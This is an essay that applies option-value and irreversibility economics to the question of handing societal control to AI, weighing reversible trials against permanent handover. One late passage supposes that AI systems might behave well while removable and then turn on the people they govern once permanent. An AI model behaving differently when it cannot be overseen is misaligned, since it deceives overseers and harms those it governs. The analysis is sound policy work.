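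*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* by Arrow and Fisher begins with Allen Kneese's complaint that the studies of pollution damage he had reviewed treated a matter of probability as certain. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, similarly treated the average future benefit of wild land as a known figure.

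Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests, and showed that a planner who works only with averages will choose the road more often than she should. This holds even if she is risk-neutral, meaning that she is indifferent between a gamble and receiving its average for certain. A risk-averse planner may have a further reason to hold back, but the argument does not need it. Fisher contrasts quasi-option value, which comes from learning and is never negative, with the earlier concept of option value that Cicchetti and Freeman developed in 1971, which depends on risk aversion and can be positive or negative.

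### The two-period model

*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) gives a simple version of the argument. A planner has a tract of wild land and two periods in which to use it. If she develops it in the first period, it stays developed in the second. Let x be 1 if the land is developed and 0 if it is wild. The benefit in the first period is B₁(x), which she knows. The benefit in the second period is B₂(x, θ), where θ is something she does not know yet, such as whether a plant on the land will prove useful. E[…] means the average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities.

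If she develops the land at once, its value over both periods is

V(1) = B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)].

If she leaves it wild and expects to learn nothing, she has to choose the second-period use by its average:

V_N(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}.

If she leaves it wild and expects to learn θ before the second period, she can choose the better use in each case:

V_L(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}].

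The last two formulas differ only in whether she chooses before or after she knows θ. Choosing afterwards cannot make her worse off, because she could ignore what she had learned and choose as she would have without it. The quasi-option value is the difference, V_L(0) − V_N(0), so it is zero or more. V(1) is the same with or without learning, since a planner who has developed the land has nothing left to choose. The prospect of learning can therefore make leaving the land wild more attractive, but it can never do the same for developing it now. Henry called this the irreversibility effect.

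Fisher and Hanemann assume that what the planner learns does not depend on whether she develops the land, and they call this assumption very important. It suits their example, a wild perennial relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Ordinary corn has to be replanted every year, so a successful hybrid could save farmers a great deal. Researchers found the plant by searching the area, and developing the land would have wiped it out. If people could learn the value of an option only by taking it, as may be partly true of life under AI, waiting would teach them much less.

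Fisher and Hanemann use partly hypothetical numbers to estimate the value of preserving the corn's land. They assume a 25% chance that preservation brings any benefit, which makes its expected future benefit $0.763 billion, against $3.111 billion for development. The quasi-option value is still $0.328 billion, because the corn might turn out to be worth more than the development. A planner who ignores learning would develop the land for any extra benefit in the first period, but because development is irreversible, she should do it only if that extra benefit is more than $0.328 billion.

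### A handover in numbers

The same model fits a choice about AI, here with figures invented for illustration. Suppose there are two periods, and people care about both equally. In each period, a human-run world is worth 0, while an AI-run world would be worth 10 if it turned out well and −10 if it turned out badly. The probability that an AI-run world would turn out well is 0.6. Nobody can reverse a handover, but people who wait learn for free, before the second period, which kind of AI-run world they would get.

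| Course | If the AI-run world is good (0.6) | If it is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over now | 20 | −20 | 4 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then hand over | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Never hand over | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is better than handing over control now if people learn while they wait. They can then hand over in the good case and refuse in the bad one, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, while handing over now is worth 4 on average. Waiting without learning looks like a mistake, because it only gives up one of the two periods. Someone who compares only the first course with the last will hand over control, because 4 is more than 0.

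The quasi-option value is 6 − 2 = 4. It also equals the 0.4 chance of a bad AI-run world times the 10 that people would lose if they were stuck in one for the second period. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, interprets it as the expected loss in the cases where the decision maker would reverse the decision if she could. He also describes it as a tax, because a government that ignored the prospect of learning would still choose correctly if it had to pay 4 to hand over control now.

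People who wait also give up the first period under AI, which would have been worth 2 to them on average. Waiting gains them 4, so its net value is 2. Waiting is also better than binding oneself never to hand over, since waiting is worth 6 and never handing over is worth 0.

### An investor's version

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) says that most business investment shares two features with clearing a forest. The firm cannot get its money back, and it can delay spending until it knows more about prices and costs. The OECD chapter gives fishing fleets as a standard example, because their owners cannot readily convert them to another use.

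Fisher restates an example from Dixit and Pindyck's 1994 book. A firm can pay a fixed cost for a factory that will make one widget per period forever. A widget sells for P today. From the next period on, the price will be (1 + u)P with probability q or (1 − d)P with probability 1 − q. If the interest rate is r, a factory built today is worth

V₀ = P + [q(1 + u)P + (1 − q)(1 − d)P] / r.

Suppose the factory costs $1,000, a widget sells for $100, the price is equally likely to rise or fall by half, and the interest rate is 10%. The factory is worth 100 + 100/0.1 = $1,100, so the firm makes an average profit of $100 by building it today. If the firm waits and the price rises to $150, the factory will be worth 150 + 150/0.1 = $1,650 and the profit will be $650. If the price falls to $50, the factory will be worth only $550, so the firm won't build it. The average profit from waiting is $325,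 or about $295 in today's money. The firm should put off a profitable investment because it can expect to make about $195 more by waiting.

Dixit and Pindyck's option value is this $195, which is what the firm can expect if it may invest now or later minus what it can expect if it must invest now or never. They compare the opportunity to invest with a call option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. In the handover example, people can expect 6 if they may choose now or later and 4 if they must choose now or never, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is 2.

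Fisher argued that the Dixit–Pindyck value and quasi-option value are equivalent. In his algebra, both reduce to the difference between the average of the best outcomes and the best of the average outcomes. That difference is 4 in the handover example, but the Dixit–Pindyck value is 2. Fisher's mistake is to cancel the first-period benefits when he subtracts one total from another. This is valid only if waiting is better both with and without learning. The condition fails in the example because people who expected to learn nothing should hand over at once.

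Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, credits Mensink and Requate with clarifying in 2005 that the two values differ, and works out how they are related in general. Quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to people who have already decided to postpone. The Dixit–Pindyck value measures what postponing is worth to people who expect to learn. To connect them, Traeger defines a simple option value, which is what people gain from being able to act later instead of never, even if they learn nothing. In the handover example this is 2 − 0 = 2. If N is the expected value of acting now minus that of never acting, people should act now only if

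N > quasi-option value + simple option value.

For the handover, N is 4 and the right-hand side is 4 + 2 = 6, so people should wait. Comparing N with the quasi-option value alone would give a tie at 4, because it ignores the fact that those who wait can still hand over later. When N is positive, the Dixit–Pindyck value is the amount by which the right-hand side exceeds N, or zero if it does not. When N is negative, acting now is worse than never acting, so the Dixit–Pindyck value is only what waiting adds compared with never acting.

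Traeger thinks that the Dixit–Pindyck value is probably the more straightforward guide to a decision, while quasi-option value and simple option value are better for understanding what the decision involves. Both approaches are useful for thinking about AI. The 4 is how much people stand to gain from learning, and the 2 is how much the cost of delay could rise before they should stop waiting. If waiting cost them a further 3, they should hand over control at once, although learning would still be worth 4 to anyone who waited.

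### The value of information in the whole decision

The instrumental value of information is a third figure that is easy to confuse with the others. In the handover example, people who will learn before the second period can expect 6. People who won't can expect 4, because their best plan is to hand over now. The prospect of learning is therefore worth 2 in the decision as a whole, although the quasi-option value is 4.

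Quasi-option value, the option value of Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is always at least as large as the value of information in the overall decision. Fisher and Hanemann prove this, and Fisher and Krutilla had said the same in 1983. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, describes quasi-option value as distinct from the value of information but bounded by it. The bound is a lower one, though the wording could easily suggest an upper one. Quasi-option value can be larger because it compares learning with waiting in ignorance, whereas the value of information compares learning with the best plan available without it, which may be better than waiting.

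Fisher and Hanemann suggest that an economist could measure quasi-option value by asking a planner what she would pay to learn the future benefits before her next decision, supposing that she does not develop the land now. A planner in the handover example would answer 4. If she were still free to hand over control immediately, she would pay no more than 2. Paying 3, for example, would leave her with 6 − 3 = 3, less than the 4 she could get by handing over without learning anything.

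The three figures change with the probability that an AI-run world would be good. In the first row of the table below, people who wait without learning never hand over control, so waiting without learning is worth 0.

| Probability of a good AI-run world | Hand over now | Wait without learning | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value | Net value of waiting | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
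| 0.4 | −4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

If the probability of a good AI-run world is 0.8, people should hand over now. If they waited anyway, they would gain 2 by learning, so the quasi-option value is positive, but they would lose more than that by waiting. The chance to learn something first is therefore not enough to make a handover premature. With these payoffs, people should wait if the probability is below two thirds and hand over if it is higher. If they could not learn, they should hand over at any probability above one half.

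The net value of waiting and the value of information match in every row, but they can differ. Suppose the probability is 0.6 and handing over in the first period would cause disruption with a loss of 5, which people could avoid by waiting. Handing over now is worth −1, while waiting and learning is worth 6. The net value of waiting is 6, because people forced to choose now or never would refuse and get 0. The value of information is only 4, because people who could wait but not learn would hand over later and get 2.

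### How much people need to learn

The example assumes that people who wait learn the truth for certain. Suppose instead that they receive a forecast which is correct with probability a, whichever kind of AI-run world they would get. If they hand over only after a favourable forecast, waiting is worth

10 × [0.6a − 0.4(1 − a)] = 10a − 4.

A perfect forecast gives 6, as before. A forecast that is right 80% of the time gives 4, the same as handing over now, and one that is right 70% of the time gives 3. A forecast that is right less than 60% of the time is worth nothing, because even after an unfavourable forecast a good AI-run world would still be more likely than a bad one, and people would hand over anyway. Graham-Tomasi makes the general point that the prospect of learning should not affect a decision if nothing people might learn could show that decision to be wrong.

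Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves that when a choice is all or nothing, people who should wait for a poor forecast should also wait for a better one. One forecast is better than another if everyone would do at least as well using it. The result does not tell people whether their forecast is good enough to wait for. For AI that is the difficult part, since nobody could check such forecasts against earlier handovers.

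However, the two-period example is unfavourable to waiting, because waiting for one period uses up half of all the time there is, whereas a handover for good could last for many generations. Suppose there are ten periods and people still need only one to learn the truth. Handing over now is worth 10 × 2 = 20, and waiting is worth 9 × 6 = 54. With ten periods, a forecast has to be right only a little more than 62% of the time to make waiting worthwhile. With perfect information, people should hand over at once only if the probability of a good AI-run world is above 10/11, or about 91%. In general the threshold is n/(n + 1) for n periods, so the longer people would have to live with a mistake, the surer they need to be to hand over without waiting. This assumes they can learn enough in one period. If they needed nine of the ten, waiting would be worth only 6.

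### When the irreversibility effect fails

A planner who can develop part of a forest has to choose how much to develop. In choices like this, expecting to learn more later often makes it best to be more cautious now, but not always. In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to turn into highways, knowing that nobody can turn a highway back into a farm. The more she expects to learn about the future value of farms and highways, the less land she should pave now.

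Epstein found a different result for someone who must decide how much of her wealth to spend before she learns what return her savings will earn. Because she can't undo her spending, the prospect of learning the return gives her a reason to save more until she knows it. But she can also expect to use her savings better once she is informed, which gives her a reason to save less and spend more today. Which effect is larger depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly she dislikes risking a given share of her wealth. If it is below 1, better information leads her to save more. If it is above 1, she saves less, and if it is exactly 1, the information makes no difference to how much she saves.

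The planner's first decision affects her later welfare only by limiting how much farmland she has left to choose from, while the saver's also determines how rich she will be. Epstein found a similar ambiguity for a firm that must order machinery before it learns the price of its product but can hire workers afterwards. The prospect of better information may lead the firm to order more machinery or less, depending on how easily workers can replace machines.

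Economists disagree about how much these exceptions matter. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (2002), Narain, Hanemann and Fisher argue that the effect holds more widely than Epstein's examples suggest. Freixas and Laffont (1984) and Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) had proposed conditions that they took to be necessary for the effect, but Narain and colleagues argue that these conditions are sufficient, not necessary. They also think that some reported failures arise only because economists defined flexibility too narrowly. They accept two genuine failures, which they consider rather special and probably unimportant in practice. But in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* (2005), they find that the effect fails when people are unwilling to trade consumption in one period for consumption in another. Epstein's more risk-averse saver is unwilling in this way, so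 her case remains an exception.

Irrevocably handing over control of a whole society is close to an all-or-nothing choice, and Epstein's exceptions do not arise there. They could arise for a country that hands over one ministry at a time. Suppose it keeps trained officials in reserve in case it wants to take some ministries back. If it expects to learn soon which ministries are in trouble, it could send each official where she was most useful, and it might reasonably decide it needs fewer of them. The prospect of better information would then lead the country to give up more of its ability to govern itself, even though it was right to delay the final step.

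## What if only handing over control can show what it is like?

In the handover example, waiting is better than acting at once because people who wait learn, without giving anything up, whether an AI-run world would be good or bad. Paul's argument casts doubt on whether they could learn this by waiting, because people may have to live in an AI-run society to find out what it is like.

### When waiting teaches nothing

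In that example, each period is worth 10 in a good AI-run world, −10 in a bad one and 0 under human control, and the chance of a good AI-run world is 0.6. Waiting is worth 6 if people learn which kind they would get and 2 if they learn nothing, so the quasi-option value is 6 − 2 = 4. If nobody can learn by waiting, it falls to 2 − 2 = 0.

An irrevocable handover in the first period is worth 4, so it now beats waiting. Traeger's rule gives the same answer, because the gain from acting now is 4, while the quasi-option value of 0 and the simple option value of 2 add up to only 2. Waiting would not show a society what handing over control is like, just as reading restaurant reviews would not show a diner how durian will taste to her.

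Waiting is worth less if people can't learn from it, but the handover is still worth 4, because it is a favourable gamble that people take twice. If the chance of a good AI-run world is 0.4 instead, an irrevocable handover is worth −4, while people who wait and learn nothing keep control and get 0. Paul's point therefore removes a reason for delay from people who already expect a handover to go well. It gives no reason to hand over to people who expect it to go badly, unless they value the discovery for itself.

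The example also assumes that people know more than Paul would allow. They know how good or bad life under AI could be and are unsure only which outcome they would get.

Her argument covers only what life under AI would be like, and people also care about other things, such as whether AI systems make sound budgets or treat minorities fairly. They can study those things without living under AI. In the example, waiting is still better if research yields a forecast that is right more than 80% of the time. So an immediate handover is better only if the part people can't learn without living under AI is large enough to keep the forecast from being that accurate.

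### Learning by taking the step

Arrow and Fisher assumed passive learning, in which information arrives while one waits. In active learning, information comes only from taking the step, or part of it. Two papers from 1984, one by J. R. Miller and F. Lad and the other Freeman's *The quasi-option value of irreversible development*, showed that active learning changes Arrow and Fisher's conclusion. Freeman assumed that developing any part of the land, however small, would reveal everything the planner wanted to know, and that leaving all of it wild would reveal nothing. Under these assumptions, leaving all of it wild is never best. The planner should either develop everything at once or develop the smallest possible plot and wait to see what that reveals.

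Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, a reply to Freeman, agreed that the case for some development is stronger if people can learn only by developing, and thought this was clear without algebra. But they asked whether development is the only source of information and how much of it people need. Off the coast of California, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. A planner who wants to know whether a wild plant has medicinal uses can pay biologists to study it, and clearing the land will not help. Fisher and Hanemann believed that most decisions about wild land were more like the plant case than the oil case.

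A handover to AI resembles both cases. Researchers can test an AI system's forecasts beforehand, as biologists test a plant. But if Paul is right, people can find out how it feels to have no say only by handing over control, which is the equivalent of drilling.

How much they would have to hand over matters a great deal. In Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, the chance of learning rises with the amount of development. A deeper well is more likely to settle whether there is oil, and felling a few trees reveals little about whether a species will die out. If the planner develops a share x of the land in the first period, she learns the facts before the second with probability

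q + λx,

where q is the chance that the information arrives anyway and λ measures how much development adds to it.

Attanasi and Montesano define the waiting value as what the planner gains from the chance that information will arrive by itself. The testing value is the additional gain when she can also learn from development. If she can only learn passively, she does best to develop all of the land or none of it, but when she can also learn by testing, it is often best to develop part of it. She may then develop some land she would otherwise have left alone. She may also spare some land she would otherwise have developed, because she can use what she learns only on land that is still wild.

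The handover example shows both the attraction of a partial step and its limits. Suppose that waiting teaches nothing, and that people can irrevocably hand over a share x of their society's decisions in the first period. Suppose also that x is their chance of learning the truth. Their expected value is then

2x + x(6 − 4x) + 2(1 − x) = 2 + 6x − 4x².

The 2x is the average result of the first period. If people learn the truth, they hand over everything else in the good case, which adds 6 to the total on average. In the bad case they cannot take back the share x, which lowers the total by 4x on average. If they learn nothing, they hand over the rest on the original odds and get 2. The total is highest when x is three quarters.

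| What the first step teaches | Best first step | Expected value | Testing value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, whatever its size | Hand over everything | 4 | 0 |
| Everything, whatever its size (Freeman's assumption) | Hand over the smallest share possible | Just under 6 | Just under 2 |
| More, the larger it is | Hand over three quarters | 4.25 | 0.25 |

If irrevocably handing over one small ministry would show people everything about an AI-run society, they should hand over only that ministry and see the result before deciding on the rest. If they learn only in proportion to the control they give up, the chance to test improves their prospects by just 0.25, because by the time they are likely to know the truth, they have little left to decide.

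### Why a trial is worth more

When x is 1, people are certain to learn the truth, but the expected value is 4, the same as if they learned nothing. Attanasi and Montesano make this point about land, saying that once the planner has developed all of it, any information she receives has "no economic value".

Likewise, if people hand control to AI systems irrevocably, what they then learn about life under AI cannot help them decide whether AI systems should govern them. It still has revelatory value if they wanted to know it for its own sake.

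A reversible trial gives them both. Suppose people let AI systems run everything for the first period and can end this without loss before the second. The first period is worth 2 on average, just as it is after an irrevocable handover. By the end of it, they know whether their AI-run world is good or bad. They continue if it is good and take back control if it is bad, so the second period is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The trial is worth 2 + 6 = 8.

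A reversible handover is worth twice as much as an irrevocable one and four times as much as waiting in ignorance. Its advantage of 4 over the irrevocable handover is the 0.4 chance of a bad AI-run world times the loss of 10 that people avoid by ending it. So if people can learn what an AI-run world is like only by experiencing it, they have a good reason to try it, but so far no reason to make the handover irrevocable.

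### How much the discovery would have to be worth

Somebody who wants the discovery for its own sake may object that these sums leave out its value. Let R be the revelatory value of everything a trial would show, and let S be the revelatory value of what only a permanent handover can show. An irrevocable handover is then worth 4 + R + S, and a trial is worth 8 + R. R appears in both, so it doesn't affect the choice, and an irrevocable handover is better only if S is more than 4.

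| Chance of a good AI-run world | Irrevocable handover | Reversible trial | R + S needed to beat never handing over | S needed to beat the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 8 | None | More than 4 |
| 0.4 | −4 | 2 | More than 4 | More than 6 |

The values in the second and third columns leave out the value of revelation. In the upper row, 4 equals the total gain people expect from the handover apart from any discovery, so what they would learn only from a permanent handover would have to be worth as much to them as all the other gains combined.

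Revelatory value must be larger to justify an irrevocable handover in the lower row, where the odds are against a good AI-run world. Such a handover leaves people worse off by 4 on average, so curiosity could justify it only if they valued the whole discovery at more than 4. Suppose they value it at 5. If they compare an irrevocable handover only with keeping control forever, they will hand over, because 5 − 4 = 1 is more than 0. But if a trial would give them 4.5 of that 5, it would be worth 2 + 4.5 = 6.5. An irrevocable handover would then gain them the last 0.5 of the discovery but leave them 5.5 worse off overall than a trial.

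A trial can be a good choice even for pessimists with no curiosity. If the chance that things go well is 0.4, they lose 2 on average in the first period but gain 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average in the second, because they continue only if the first went well.

The expected loss from making the handover permanent also grows with time, because a bad AI-run world loses 10 in every period after the trial, while the discovery belongs mostly to the first generation. In general, S must exceed the chance of a bad world times the total loss over those periods. If there are ten periods and the trial takes up one of them, S has to be more than 36 when the chance of a bad world is 0.4, and more than 54 when it is 0.6.

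### What only permanence could show

S is not obviously zero. People in a trial know that they can end it, and this may affect their whole experience of it. A volunteer who spends a week in a prison cell learns about the food, the noise and the boredom, but she doesn't learn what it is like to have no release date. During a trial of AI control, citizens might go on following politics and training officials in case they needed them. If the handover were permanent, they might stop, and might feel relief, or grief, or after a while nothing much.

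Most of what people say they are curious about would probably show up in a trial, though. They could see how they spent their days when AI systems made the decisions, whether they trusted the courts, and what happened to ambition when nobody could rise to high office. A long trial would also begin to show them how their preferences changed, which is what Paul asks people to want to discover. It would leave out only the experience of finality and its effects. Someone could value that experience highly, but wanting to know what it is like to have no way back is much more unusual than wanting to know what an AI-run world is like.

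Permanence might also reveal how the AI systems behave once nobody can remove them. A government on probation has a reason to behave well, and AI systems might have one too. If so, a trial would be less informative than the example assumes. Suppose a trial points to the right answer only 80% of the time. At a 0.6 chance of a good AI-run world, the second period is worth 4 instead of 6, which makes the trial worth 6 in total. S then has to be more than 2 for an irrevocable handover to be the better choice. If the trial teaches nothing useful, it is worth 4, the same as an irrevocable handover, and even slight curiosity about permanence could be enough to favor the handover.

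The case for an irrevocable handover is strongest if only handing over control can show what it is like, because the less people can learn from a trial, the more they have left to learn from a permanent handover and the less they give up by choosing it. But one thing they have left to learn is whether the systems will turn on the people they govern. People need that information before they decide, more than any other, and after an irrevocable handover they would learn it too late to use it.

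### Collingridge's dilemma

Governments face a milder version of this problem with most new technologies. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can easily change or restrict it, but they can't yet foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover early and correct cheaply.

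His dilemma combines active learning with a way back that gets harder. An irrevocable handover is the extreme case, since people would learn the most at the very point where going back became impossible. Economists who have modelled AI adoption differ in their recommendations mainly because they make different assumptions about how people learn and whether they can go back.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, assumes passive learning. In its model, a planner decides when each sector of an economy should switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The paper's example is secondary education, where schools might be unable to get rid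 of language models even after it was clear that students were learning less.

The planner learns simply by watching the years go by without a disaster, and she learns equally fast however many sectors have switched. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption for simplicity, though they think it is reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. A sector should switch when

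αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the extra output the sector would gain now. Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is how soon it would come if so, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The brackets contain what the sector would lose if it could not switch back, which is the output of the old technology and the amount by which the damage δ exceeds the output of the new one. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus a growth rate g turns a yearly loss that lasts forever into a present value.

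They conclude that adoption should be gradual, slow at first and faster once a disaster looks unlikely. In their numerical example, the probability of a disaster starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology could not go back. Under their learning formula, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year and the old one at 2%, the last sectors should switch after about 40 years.

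If the new technology grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower for a better technology because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage. With their discount rate of 4%, a loss that starts at $1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of about $71 at 2.6% growth and $500 at 3.8%. A few years' delay matters little by comparison. The result holds only when the possible damage is large. If the possible damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

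Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects to the assumption that society can discover the harm without using any AI. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), he calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing. A laboratory can find the direct effects of an AI system, he argues, but not how millions of people will change their behaviour in response. For example, an AI system that makes essays easy to fake might demotivate students at first and later give them better personal tuition. Gans is concerned with how people react and Paul with what an experience is like, but in both cases people have to take part in order to learn.

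In his model, AI brings a benefit b in each of two periods and, with probability μ, also does damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, a regulator discovers this with a probability equal to the share of the economy that has adopted it. If society can reverse its decision, adopting AI everywhere in the first period is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

where δ is now the weight on the second period. With b = 10, d = 20, μ = 0.4 and δ = 1, this is 10 − 8 + 6 = 8, so the reversible trial in the handover example is a case of Gans's model. With these payoffs a trial is worthwhile whenever the probability of harm is below two thirds. Without learning, the limit would be one half.

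Gans then compares what regulators should do in the first period with what they should do if they could learn nothing.

| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Stronger reason to adopt early | Optimists should adopt less at first; pessimists may have reason to adopt some |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists should adopt less at first; no change for pessimists |

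The handover example gives a rough idea of how much people should hand over when they learn by doing and cannot go back. Optimists who put the chance of a good AI-run world at 0.6 should hand over three quarters of their decisions at first instead of all of them. Mild pessimists who put it at 0.48 would hand over nothing if they could not learn, but with learning they should hand over about 46% under Gans's assumptions, which is worth roughly 0.7 to them on average. For people who put the chance at 0.4, even the prospect of learning does not justify any irrevocable step.

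So learning by doing strengthens the case for early adoption most clearly when people can go back. Gans (2025) also says, in the abstract of the published version, *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, that reversibility strengthens the case for speed. In a newspaper article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends more small-scale experiments, while people can still limit the damage, instead of a pause in AI development. Acemoglu and Lensman likewise name experiments in a few sectors as an important subject for future work. Neither model is about who governs or includes any value for discovery.

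*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) focuses on how large an experiment must be to be useful. It quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, as saying that the only way to address the risks of AI is "to ship product and learn". In the paper's model, a developer can first release an AI system to a limited number of users. The chance of learning something from n users is (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number that would make learning certain and α is less than 1. If α is 0.5, a test on a quarter of κ users has a 50% chance of being informative, and a test on a hundredth of κ has a 10% chance. Because the first few users add the most to the chance of learning, some testing is worthwhile whenever full release looks too risky. The paper recommends that a regulator either allow full release immediately or require a test and use the result to decide whether the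 system may go on the market. It gives Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example of such a test.

All of this assumes the developer can withdraw the system after the test. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as the special case in which the future has no weight in the decision. A test then has no later use, so a regulator who expects harm should not run one. They also allow for technologies where only use by the whole population is sure to reveal the effects. An AI-run society may be close to that. If one town in a hundred let AI systems govern it, the residents would learn something about how AI manages streets and schools, but a human parliament would still make their laws, and anyone who disliked the experiment could move to another town.

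## Does the case for keeping options open survive when values are unknown or will change?

In the handover example, a reversible trial is worth 8 and an irrevocable handover is worth 4. Both figures are based on the assumption that people can say in advance how good or bad life under AI would be, which Paul denies. They are also based on the assumption that people who have lived through a trial will judge it by the values they held when it began. On Paul's account, a transformative experience changes those values.

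### A ranking without numbers

Let g be what people would gain from one period in a good AI-run world, compared with a period under human control, and let b be what they would lose in a bad one. Economists can show that a trial is better than an irrevocable handover without knowing how large g and b are or how likely either world is. They do need those numbers to say how much the trial is worth.

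| Course | If the AI-run world is good | If it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Irrevocable handover | 2g | −2b |
| Reversible trial | 2g | −b |
| Wait, learn, then choose | g | 0 |
| Never hand over | 0 | 0 |

If the AI-run world is good, people continue the trial and get the same outcome as under an irrevocable handover. If it is bad, they end the trial and lose b once instead of twice. The trial therefore dominates the irrevocable handover, meaning that it never does worse and does better when the AI-run world is bad.

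This argument needs less information than most replies to Paul. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa, who imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, though nobody can describe it, so it is rational to look without knowing what looking is like. People who choose a trial don't even need to know that the experience will be good, as long as they can tell afterwards whether they would rather go back.

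Paul answers the mystery box by arguing that people who rely on such reports are not choosing by what the experience would be like, and that to choose authentically they must assign the experience's value themselves. A trial lets them do that after they have lived under AI and while they can still act on their judgment.

One assumption of the argument is that people can keep the way back open for free. The argument still holds if going back is expensive, because people can decline to pay and be no worse off than after an irrevocable handover. But if a country has to pay reserve officials throughout the trial, at a cost of k, it gets 2g − k in a good AI-run world rather than 2g, and the trial no longer dominates. The country then has to weigh k against the chance of a bad AI-run world and how bad it would be, which requires the numbers that Paul says it cannot have.

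A permanent handover must also reveal nothing more that people value, and AI systems must govern equally well during the first period whether or not people can remove them. Finally, the people who decide whether to end the trial must judge it by the standards of those who began it.

Even if all of this holds, dominance does not show that anyone should begin a trial. A trial is better than never handing over control if the AI-run world is good and worse if it is bad, and a society that can't estimate g, b or the odds can't tell whether the possible gain outweighs the possible loss. Paul's objection therefore weakens the case for trying AI control at all, though not the case against making it irrevocable.

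### When the odds are imprecise

In *Quasi-option value and hard uncertainty*, Basili (1998) tries to extend quasi-option value to people who cannot state exact probabilities. He represents their beliefs with a non-additive measure, in which the weights on an event and its opposite need not add up to 1. A society might give a weight of 0.5 to a good AI-run world and 0.3 to a bad one, and leave 0.2 unassigned because it has too little evidence. Basili calls quasi-option value under such imprecise beliefs "h-option value". He describes it as an uncertainty premium in favour of preservation, and says that people should include it when comparing the total value of their options.

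The handover example shows how such a premium might arise. One cautious rule gives all the unassigned weight to the worst outcome. If a good period is again worth 10 and a bad one −10, the irrevocable handover is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 20 = 0, and the trial is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5. With exact odds of 0.6 and 0.4, they were worth 4 and 8. Caution lowers both values but widens the gap between them, so the option to reverse the handover is worth 5 instead of 4.

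This deals with only part of Paul's objection. Imprecise weights replace the probabilities, but the calculation still uses 10 and −10 for the outcomes, and Paul's main complaint is that people cannot know those values. But not knowing how bad an AI-run world could be is no reason to give up the option to leave it, because the worse it could be, the more people gain from being able to leave after one period.

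### When the judges change

A different problem, Paul explains, is that if an experience itself makes you happy that you had it, you have no independent way to judge whether it was right for you. In Paul's lobotomy example, being content afterwards is no reason to have the operation.

The same thing could happen to a whole society. In *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, Sebo and Paul argue that when people try to use evidence and reason to do the most good, unforeseeable changes in what they care about limit their ability to make informed, rational and authentic plans, both individually and collectively. A trial of AI control is a collective plan that depends on a later verdict from people who will have lived under AI control during the trial.

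Suppose that people who get a bad AI-run world come to approve of it during the trial with probability c. If they do, they will not use the way back. Judged by the values people hold today, the trial is then worth

2 + 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × c × 10 = 8 − 4c.

The 2 is the average value of the first period. The next term comes from the good world, which people rightly continue, and the last from the bad world, which they have learned to like. The trial is worth 8 if c is 0, as before, 6 if c is 0.5, and 4 if c is 1. An irrevocable handover is also worth 4, because when c is 1 people are certain to stay. They would still have the legal right to end AI control, but it would be worth nothing by their present values.

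For pessimists, the chance that a trial will change the people judging it can be a reason not to start. If the chance of a good AI-run world is 0.4, the trial is worth 2 − 6c. That is still better than an irrevocable handover, which is worth −4, unless c is 1. But the trial is better than keeping control only if c is below one third. A society that thinks AI rule would probably be bad, and that people would quite likely get used to it, should therefore refuse even a trial that it could end without loss.

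### Approval as a discovery

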